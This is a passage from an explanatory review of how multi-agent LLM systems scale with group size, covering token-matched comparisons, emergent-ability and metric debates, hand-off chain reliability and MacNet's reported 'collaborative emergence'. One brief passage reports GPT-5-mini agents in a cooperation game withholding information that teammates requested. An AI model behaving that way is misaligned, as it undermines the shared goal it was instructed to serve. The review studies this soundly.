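The experiment gave each group the same amount of time, not the same number of tokens, so larger groups had far more computation. Agents joined one at a time, every 30 seconds for the first hour and every three seconds after that. The 1,024 agents had up to 800 times as much total working time as the single agent, and they scored 62% higher. A single agent would need about 200 days to work for as long. An operator with a six-hour deadline can't wait that long, so the whole gain is useful to them, regardless of how much of it comes from the extra computation.

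### How much of the gain is extra computation

Zarov and colleagues did match the number of tokens, for teams of up to eight specialists. In one comparison, a single agent had to write as many tokens as the largest team before submitting its answer. In another, eight agents attempted the task without communicating, and another copy of the model read their work and picked one answer. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

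| Benchmark | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent, as many tokens as the team of 8 | Eight separate agents, one answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
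| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

JobBench is the clearest example of shrinking returns. The first two specialists added about 4.5 points each, the next two added about 2 points each, and the last four added 0.7 points each. Proof scores peaked with up to four specialists, and software engineering scores peaked with up to two. On command-line tasks, every team did worse than a single agent.

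On the 11 benchmarks where the team of eight had beaten a single agent, the single agent with extra tokens recovered about four fifths of the team's combined gain. This suggests that most of the apparent effect of teamwork comes from extra computation. The eight separate agents came within a point of the team on average over 14 benchmarks. They did best on web search, where one of eight attempts often finds the answer and the selector can recognise it, as the formula for repeated attempts requires. They did much worse than the team on JobBench, where the work has to be divided and put back together.

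The team's remaining advantage is mainly speed. Zarov and colleagues estimate that the single agent took about three times as long as the team to use the same number of tokens, and that the separate agents took 1.8 times as long because they had to wait for the slowest attempt and then for the selector. On most benchmarks, the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order contained between 26% and 50% of the team's tokens. A team can't finish faster than that chain, so dividing the work made it roughly two to four times as fast as writing every token in sequence.

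The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence, n workers finish it 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one. With s at 10%, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast, 100 are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast as one. Zarov and colleagues cite an example from Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had 16 agents write a compiler in parallel. Adding agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same bug.

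The largest team had no advantage on longer tasks either. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, a single agent's final average score was 0.185. Teams with up to two, four and eight specialists scored 0.192, 0.198 and 0.181. The teams fell behind at first because they had to hire and plan, but the two smaller teams overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours.

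The size of the gain also depends on the model. With up to eight specialists, Avalon-M1-Mini gained 3.6 points on average over 16 benchmarks. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, lost 2.7 and 5.2 points under the same arrangement. They had not trained with the tools it uses, so they may have struggled with the tools rather than with teamwork. Either way, a curve measured with one model may not hold for another, and better training for teamwork could raise the returns to adding agents.

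These comparisons stop at nine agents. For larger teams with a fixed model, Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores also rose with diminishing returns as those teams grew.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced the final proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and able to message one another. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. Nobody attempted the problem with a single agent.

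If the proof is correct, it shows that a group of this size can contribute to a major result without coordination consuming all of its effort. But it doesn't show how capability depends on size. Suppose each agent had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of finding the proof. A group of 1,000 would then succeed about 10% of the time and a group of 10,000 about 63% of the time, with no threshold. If the problem instead required at least 5,000 cooperating agents, a group of 10,000 would also succeed, so a single success at that size is consistent with both gradual growth and a jump.

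It also can't separate the group's contribution from those of the model, the computation and the people who directed the work. Runs with one, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same problem would help, particularly if the smaller groups had more time to compensate. Even then, a yes-or-no result on a single problem would be weak evidence unless the researchers repeated each run many times.

### Tasks on which groups lose

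The gradual view also has to account for groups that do worse than one agent. The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked separately and pooled their results. In decentralised groups, they exchanged messages as equals, and in centralised groups, they reported to an orchestrator. Hybrid groups had an orchestrator, but the other agents could also talk to one another.

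The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a centralised group scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On web browsing, decentralised groups gained 9.2%. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute these losses to the fixed token budget, since tokens that agents spend informing one another can't be used for reasoning, and to each agent seeing only part of the plan.

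By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent groups multiplied errors 17.2 times, because nobody checked an agent's work before it reached the final answer, while centralised groups multiplied them 4.4 times. In one-step tests such as writing a short function, by contrast, they say agents can outvote a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also report a saturation effect, in which adding agents helps when a single agent does badly and hurts when it already does well. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents on the score is proportional to

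0.040 − 0.236x,

where x is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is zero at x = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. This 45% is a critical value without a jump, since the formula makes the benefit shrink steadily to zero and then turn into a small loss.

The 45% figure is much less certain than its precision suggests. The whole model explains about 37% of the variation in scores on data it was not fitted to. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out that the interaction behind the 45% is no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for related results, and that Kim and colleagues offer the figure as a rule of thumb, not a universal law. The gain is also calculated as the group's score minus the single agent's score, so it looks smaller when the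 single agent does well by chance. This alone could account for some of the apparent saturation.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shopping and telephone problems. They compared a single agent with a group of three copies of the same model. One copy planned and talked to the customer, another looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the tokens that both sides could write, basing the limit on the single agent's use.

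Across the 12 combinations of model and subject in the main analysis, the group scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points. In two of these combinations, the single agent was weak enough for the saturation rule to predict a gain, but the group scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit for those two, the group at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times its median token use. The group also did not make measurably fewer wrong changes to the records, although preventing them is the main benefit one would hope for from an extra check.

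This result is better evidence about one design than about groups in general. The planning agent could not see the exact specifications of the tools that the records agent used, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the main test with it. They compared one agent with three, so their results don't show what happens as a group grows beyond three.

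In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) doubled the size of a group of agents in a game designed to make cooperation as easy as possible. Each agent held some pieces of information and had tasks that required four pieces, most of them held by others. Agents could see who held what and lost nothing by sharing. Their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5-mini completed 37.6% of the tasks that perfectly cooperating agents could complete when there were ten of them, and 30.3% when there were 20. These shares assume maximums of about 200 tasks for ten agents and 400 for 20. Yadav and colleagues report a collapse in "pipeline efficiency" from 95.1% to 30.3%, but those two percentages measure different things. The figure for ten agents is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the pieces, while the figure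 for 20 agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, as it does for all eight models.

| Model | Tasks completed, 10 agents | Tasks completed, 20 agents | Share of maximum, 10 agents | Share of maximum, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
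| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 17.2% | 18.4% |

On a like-for-like basis, the experiment supports the gradual view more than a breakdown. Seven of the eight models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with ten, though most of them completed somewhat fewer per agent. The output of the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did not grow, but it varied so much between runs that the true change could be a substantial rise or fall.

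The same game shows that the rules can matter much more than the number of agents. GPT-5-mini often withheld information that others had asked for. When the researchers answered every request automatically, it reached 95% of the maximum with ten agents. Three explicit instructions (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit as soon as you can) roughly doubled its output, while doubling the number of agents raised it by about 61%.

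### What the threshold view can answer

Defenders of the threshold view can object that these researchers tested few sizes. Zhan and colleagues' five-program average has no data points between eight and 32 agents, the range where it grew fastest. But if adding agents never lowers the score, a jump in the average within that range can't be larger than the total rise of 5.8 points. A single program could still have jumped by up to 29 points if the other four didn't change. The results don't limit how large a jump could be beyond the largest size tested.

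A smooth average can also conceal many small thresholds. The software scores combine a large number of hidden tests. Suppose groups of agents abruptly became able to pass each test at a different size, and those sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average would then follow much the same slow curve as repeated attempts at tasks of varied difficulty. A smooth average is enough to predict the average at the next group size, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change in a particular ability, which may be the one a safety evaluator cares about.

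The choice of tasks also favours smooth curves. A single agent could pass 34% of the tests for pandoc, so the larger groups were extending something that one agent could already do in part. The groups also consisted of copies of one model with the same basic abilities, whereas a threshold in connectivity matters most when agents hold skills, information or access that the others lack, as in the example of the five specialists. In most of these groups any agent could message any other, so adding members does not test what happens when a sparse network becomes connected.

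These experiments also could not detect the reliability threshold, because it appears when the agents themselves get better, and the researchers kept the model fixed while they added agents. To look for it, researchers would have to repeat the experiments at every group size with several models of different accuracy.

The most informative test would use tasks that one agent fails however many tokens it gets, because no single agent has everything the task requires. Yadav and colleagues came closest with a game in which agents depend on information that others hold, but they tested only two network sizes and let every agent contact every other.

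## The case that jumps come from the metric

Whether growth looks smooth can depend on how it is scored. Zhan and colleagues gave groups credit for each hidden test their software passed, and scores on pandoc rose gradually to 55%. If they had counted only programs that passed every test, all the groups would have scored zero on pandoc, and the first group to pass them all would have seemed to jump from zero to complete success. The view that jumps come from the metric grew out of a dispute about single language models, where the model grows rather than the number of agents.

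### Emergent abilities in single models

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability by extending the trend from small models. They compared the pattern to a phase transition and cited Huberman and Hogg's 1987 paper.

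Their examples came from five families of models. On a test of short sums and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed.

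The size at which an ability appeared varied between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance and two models more than twice as large did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. All these models are now several generations old. Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curves and whether anyone could have predicted the rise.

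### How a smooth improvement becomes a steep score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation of the same curves. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. Average loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, so suppose that it falls as a power of model size M:

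loss = (M/c)^(−a), and therefore p = exp(−(M/c)^(−a)),

where a and c are positive constants. The chance of getting a single token right then rises smoothly towards 100%. If an answer has L tokens, the grader accepts it only when all of them are right, and errors are independent, the score is about p^L. A metric that counts wrong tokens instead gives about L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to the error rate. The table applies both to answers of 20 tokens.

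| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

One of the best-known jumps fits this account fairly well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier figures showing that GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% with six billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, the chance of getting each digit right was about 22%, 43% and 93%. The first gain came from roughly doubling the model and the second from making it 13 times as large, so per-digit accuracy did not rise faster with each doubling. The largest rise in the score also falls in the wide gap between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

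By this formula, the loss per token must fall 22-fold to raise the score from 10% to 90%, however long the answer is. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper relative to model size, so under the steepening test, the rise produced by the all-or-nothing metric counts as a crossover.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time gives a perfect 20-token answer about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero, and a reader may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

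The argument for multiple-choice questions is slightly different, because their answers are short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark applies a pass mark to a hidden score that changes continuously. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the average score rises from 45 to 55 as models get larger. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the pass rate rises from 2% to 98%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it rises only from 40% to 60%. The pass rate therefore rises more sharply when the questions are about equally hard for the model.

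### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored answers from four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, that had multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When the researchers instead counted the edits needed to correct the same answers, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

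They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. If the jumps came from the abilities themselves, they should appear under any reasonable metric. But in a hand-made list of claimed emergent abilities, the jumps appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and two of those metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

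Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. In networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying a whole set of characters correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in language models.

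Berti and colleagues question the rescoring. Counting edits is an odd way to judge arithmetic, since 2724 is only one edit away from 9724 but wrong by 7,000. Some of the rescored curves are irregular. The accuracy curves look smooth on a logarithmic axis, but they still rise from under 10% to nearly 100% between the two largest models. Four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, are also too few to establish whether capability rises smoothly or jumps.

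Schaeffer and colleagues say that they dispute only earlier claims to have found emergent abilities in language models, and that models may still have such abilities. But people often cite their result to support three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the underlying ability improved smoothly, that the jump is unimportant, and that it was predictable.

### Whether the underlying ability improves smoothly

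If the metric alone causes jumps, they should vanish under any continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues found some that remained in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted each model's scores on 12 benchmarks against its average training loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

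Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the right answer turned upwards at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score began improving earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but before the turning point no model beat 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25% on every question. The early improvement therefore came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, not from knowing more right ones. A smooth curve can also mislead if its early part measures something other than the ability in question.

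Performance rose gradually after the turning point, so the curve has a kink but no jump. The size of the largest connected group in a random network follows the same kind of curve. The evidence for the kink comes from three large training runs, because the 28 smaller models never reached it.

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used small models and trained 200 of each size, identical except for the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

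At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Whether a published curve based on one model per size has a jump is therefore partly luck. For example, if 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size will see a jump from failure to success 36% of the time, a drop from success to failure 16% of the time, and no change otherwise.

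The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so they did not come from the scoring. The experiment also had a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared. The apparent threshold was higher, at the sizes where most runs succeeded.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models. They reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, they split into two clusters, and the split also appeared in the loss. With over 20%, they all scored around the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level reliably with 10%. Much of the difference was whether a copy had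 learned to answer in the required format, so the experiment is better evidence about how models acquire a habit than about how they acquire knowledge.

Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of digits that had begun to repeat. The probability it gave to the right digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

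Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing ability, so the jump corresponds to a change inside the model. But the largest model they tested had only 410 million parameters. Their main tests used a single example per task, though they report that the findings also hold with several.

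Average loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns individual skills abruptly. When Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network to compute 16 outputs, the total loss fell in steps, each occurring when the network learned one of the outputs. A language model learns many skills at different times, so the many small drops in its loss look like a smooth decline. Pooling models has a similar effect. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that covered thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Those models came from many developers, so abilities that appeared abruptly at different sizes would have blended into a gradual curve.

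*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all. The evidence supports smoothness for average loss, for the chance that a training run succeeds, and for some tasks such as GPT-3's arithmetic, but not for every ability in every model.

### Whether the jump matters

Even where the underlying ability improves smoothly, the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. In the million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues used, a single bad move ruins the solution. For such tasks, a rise from 1% to 82% in fully correct answers makes a useless system useful, even if it results from a smooth rise in accuracy per token from 80% to 99%.

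For other tasks, partial credit better reflects how useful an answer is. A translation with two wrong words is nearly as useful as a perfect one to a reader who can correct them, and a report with four sound chapters out of five is still worth having. On these tasks, an exact-match score shows a jump in usefulness that no user would notice. The right metric depends on what happens to an almost correct answer when someone uses it, which a performance curve doesn't show. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments do not test this, so they do not support the claim that jumps are unimportant.

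### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Finding a smooth measure after a jump is much easier than using one to forecast the jump. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the metric objection and tested it on six BIG-Bench tasks. Loss on the correct answers was improving in small models while their scores remained near chance, but the researchers could not predict from it the size at which scores would start to rise.

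Whole-answer accuracy is hard to forecast partly because small differences in per-token accuracy compound. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will get 97% of tokens right, give or take two points. If errors are independent, between 36% and 82% of its 20-token answers will be perfect. The pattern of errors also matters. A model that gets 95% of tokens right will get 36% of 20-token answers perfect if its errors are independent, but 95% if the errors are all in one answer out of 20 that is wrong throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, and treat p^L as an approximation.

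*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a further problem with multiple-choice scores. The probability of the correct option may grow predictably, but whether the model picks that option also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. If the correct option has 30%, the model picks it when the others have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not when one of them has 40%. A forecaster must therefore also predict how probability will shift among the wrong options.

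Forecasts based on loss have a poor record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from two earlier projects and found that task scores followed a predictable law less than half the time. Of the rest, some rose suddenly, some fell and then rose or rose and then fell, and some showed no trend. The paper limits this conclusion to current practice and allows that better methods may succeed.

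Du and colleagues' turning point is a partial remedy. Developers can predict a planned model's average loss fairly well, so once they know that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, they can estimate which future models will have it. But they learn this threshold only after some model has passed it, and it applies only to models trained on comparable text. Zhao and colleagues' results also imply that near the critical size, no one can forecast more than a probability.

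Schaeffer and colleagues made several predictions that their tests confirmed, such as how accuracy declines as answers get longer, but these predictions all concerned models that already existed. The tests show that some jumps had a regular explanation, and leave open whether anyone could have predicted those jumps before developers trained the models.

### Chains of hand-offs

In a group of agents, a chain of hand-offs corresponds to a long exact answer. For example, one agent finds the data, another cleans it, a third analyses it and a fourth writes up the result. If each hand-off succeeds independently with probability h, and all k hand-offs must succeed, the chain delivers finished work with probability h^k.

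| Success per hand-off | 5 hand-offs | 20 hand-offs | 50 hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

Raising the success rate of each hand-off from 90% to 99% modestly increases the share of tasks that a short chain of agents finishes. A chain of 50 goes from finishing almost none of its tasks to finishing most of them. Anyone who recorded only finished tasks would report that the group had suddenly gained an ability, even though every agent had improved gradually.

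The formula can also make a steady change look like a collapse. If adding agents lengthens the chain from 5 hand-offs to 50 and each hand-off still succeeds 98% of the time, the share of finished work falls from 90% to 36%, even though neither the agents nor their communication has got worse.

This steep rise is not a phase transition, because no critical value of h separates chains that work from chains that don't. With 20 hand-offs, the share of work finished rises from 10% to 90% as h rises from 89% to 99.5%. With 200, the same rise happens between 98.9% and 99.95%. The range gets narrower as the chain grows, but it also moves towards 100%, whereas the critical accuracy in majority voting stays at 50% for any number of voters. For every h below 100%, a long enough chain will almost always fail. The rise also doesn't get steeper when measured by the failure rate per hand-off, which has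 to fall by a factor of more than 20 in both cases.

Real groups depart from the formula when someone can repair a failed hand-off. If a checker catches every failure and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, one retry raises h from 90% to 99% and a 20-step chain's chance of success from 12% to 82%. Failures that share a cause, such as a misleading instruction that every agent reads, break the independence assumption, as clustered errors in a long answer do.

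Hand-offs have one advantage over tokens for studying such a rise, because they are separate events that a log can record. Researchers can therefore measure h directly and check whether h^k matches the share of finished work. If it does, a jump in that share can be explained without a threshold in the network. If the share rises much faster than h^k, something else has changed, such as how agents recover from failures or divide the job. Researchers should make this comparison before attributing a jump reported for a group, such as the one in MacNet, to the number of agents.

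## Does the reported jump from adding agents survive another scale and metric?

The best-known claim that capability jumps with the number of agents concerns MacNet, a system from Tsinghua University. In *Scaling Large-Language-Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) report "collaborative emergence" as the network grows. They say its solution quality follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then fast, then levels off, and they compare this to the emergent abilities of single language models.

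MacNet arranges agents in a network of nodes and one-way links, without loops. An agent at each node writes or revises a solution. Another agent on each link criticises that solution and tells the agent at the next node what to improve. Only the revised solution travels onwards, which limits how much text each agent reads. Where several links meet, the agent at the node merges the incoming solutions. All the agents run GPT-3.5, each with one of 4,000 role descriptions written by GPT-4.

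Qian and colleagues tested six layouts: a chain, a star, a tree, a layered network, a random network and a mesh in which every pair of nodes is linked. The first version of the paper went up to 50 nodes, and the version presented at the ICLR 2025 conference repeatedly doubles the number of nodes, from 1 to 64. Each node and each link has its own agent, so a 64-node mesh contains 2,080 agents, while a 64-node chain contains 127.

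### The slow start and the logarithmic axis

The fitted curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of nodes. If V is the number of nodes, it has the form

quality = A / (1 + e^(−β(ln V − ln K))) + δ.

Since e^(β ln V) is V^β, this is the same as

quality = A × V^β / (V^β + K^β) + δ.

Here δ is the floor, A is the total gain above it, K is the number of nodes at which half the gain is reached, and β sets the steepness. The function is smooth everywhere, with no kink or jump at K, so K is not a critical value.

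If β is at most 1, each added node helps less than the one before. The table shows the gains for K = 16, in percentage points of A.

| Nodes | Share of gain reached, β = 1 | Added by the last doubling, β = 1 | Added per node, β = 1 | Added per node, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 11% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 8.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 33% | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 50% | 16.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
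| 32 | 67% | 16.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 80% | 13.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With β = 1, each added node helps less than the last, so the curve has no slow start on an ordinary axis. It seems to take off around eight nodes on a logarithmic axis because each doubling takes up the same width but adds twice as many nodes as the previous one. The β = 2 curve starts slowly even on an ordinary axis, because each added node helps more than the last until the network has about nine nodes.

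The claim therefore depends heavily on β, and Qian and colleagues don't report its fitted value. They do say that most layouts level off at around 16 to 32 nodes, which allows a rough guess. If half the gain had arrived by 8 nodes and 90% by 32, β would be about 1.6, and each added node would help more than the last only up to about the third. The first version of the paper says that quality "initially rises rapidly before reaching a saturation point", which sounds more like diminishing returns than a slow start. In any case, fitting a curve with four adjustable constants to seven sizes per layout can't determine β very precisely.

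Even a fitted β somewhat above 1 would not prove that returns grow at first. The earlier formula for repeated attempts always has diminishing returns, but on a logarithmic axis its curve is S-shaped and about as steep as a logistic curve with β = 1.4.

### Counting agents instead of nodes

A mesh with V nodes has V(V + 1)/2 agents, or about V²/2. Counting agents instead of nodes therefore roughly halves β, because V^β is roughly proportional to the number of agents raised to the power β/2. For example, β = 1.6 per node becomes β = 0.8 per agent, which means that each added agent helps less than the one before. A chain, star or tree has 2V − 1 agents, so this change roughly doubles K and hardly affects β.

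The size at which quality levels off also depends on whether size is counted in nodes or agents. A range of 16 to 32 nodes means 31 to 63 agents in a chain but 136 to 528 in a mesh. Qian and colleagues emphasise that collaborative emergence occurs at a much smaller scale than emergence in neural networks, which they place between 10^18 and 10^24. But each MacNet node is a complete, trained language model, so the two scales measure different things.

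The number of links also determines the amount of computation. A 64-node mesh has 2,016 links and a 64-node chain has 63, so agents in the mesh hold 32 times as many conversations. Qian and colleagues find that denser networks tend to do better, and attribute this to shorter paths between agents. Some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

### Four benchmarks in one average

The quality score averages four very different benchmarks. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam described earlier. In HumanEval the agents write short programs, in SRDD they write whole software projects, and in CommonGen-Hard they write coherent sentences using given concepts. The first two are scored on correct answers, while the scores for the other two combine several aspects of quality.

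An average of this kind can hide large differences in opposite directions. In the main comparison of methods, MacNet's chain scored 66% on MMLU, while a single GPT-3.5 agent that reasoned step by step scored 35%. On HumanEval, the chain scored 37% and the single agent 61%. The chain's average over all four benchmarks was only three points higher than the single agent's.

The single agent's 35% on MMLU is also surprisingly low. OpenAI reported 70% for GPT-3.5 in 2023, using five worked examples in the prompt. Some of the network's gain may therefore come from recovering an ability the model already had, for instance by giving answers in a form the grader accepts.

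Scores can depend heavily on the grading method. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested another multi-agent system, AgentVerse, on a set of mathematics problems. It scored 79.0% when a language model extracted and checked the answers, but 25.6% when a text-matching rule graded them.

### Whether rare ideas explain the rise

Qian and colleagues attribute the rise to sampling. Language models produce some words and ideas only rarely, so a network needs many interactions before these turn up. In their conference slides, *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and Xie report that the number of aspects agents discuss and the length of their solutions grow rapidly once a network reaches 8 or 16 nodes.

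This mechanism can produce an apparent take-off without a threshold. Suppose a useful consideration comes up in 1% of conversations, and each link in a mesh carries one conversation. By the same formula for repeated attempts, the chance that it comes up at least once is 6% with four nodes, 25% with eight, 70% with 16 and 99% with 32. These are the sizes at which the slides show a take-off. The chance rises fast because the number of conversations grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

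In a chain, the same consideration would have a 14% chance of appearing with 16 nodes and a 27% chance with 32. A chain would need 121 nodes to reach the mesh's 70%. If sampling were the main cause, chains should level off at far larger sizes than meshes. But Qian and colleagues report that most layouts level off at similar numbers of nodes.

A second piece of evidence also counts against the explanation. The researchers removed the agents' role descriptions and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. This should suppress most rare ideas, but quality fell by an average of only 2.69% in the first version of the paper and 3.67% in the slides. (The test would be less telling if the networks were small, since rare ideas would then seldom have appeared anyway.)

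Qian and colleagues also compared MacNet with baselines that made as many model calls. Majority voting over independent answers gained only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents. This is good evidence that MacNet does something voting does not, but it isn't a fair test of the sampling explanation, because voting keeps only the most common answer and discards rare ideas.

A more informative baseline would let one agent revise its own work as often as the network does. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, made a similar comparison with groups of up to 30 agents built on small open models. Before revising, agents read either one another's answers or only their own. On hard arithmetic word problems, accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 16.4 points when agents read one another's answers and by 18.2 points when they reread only their own.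 In a third condition, agents saw answers to unrelated problems, and the group's answers ended up about as varied as when agents reread their own.

These results suggest that much of the apparent benefit of discussion comes from a second look at the problem. The critic agents in MacNet give specific instructions instead of just showing their answers, so they may add more than a second look does, but a comparison with voting that uses the same number of calls can't measure how much.

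### Cheap mixed groups and strong uniform ones

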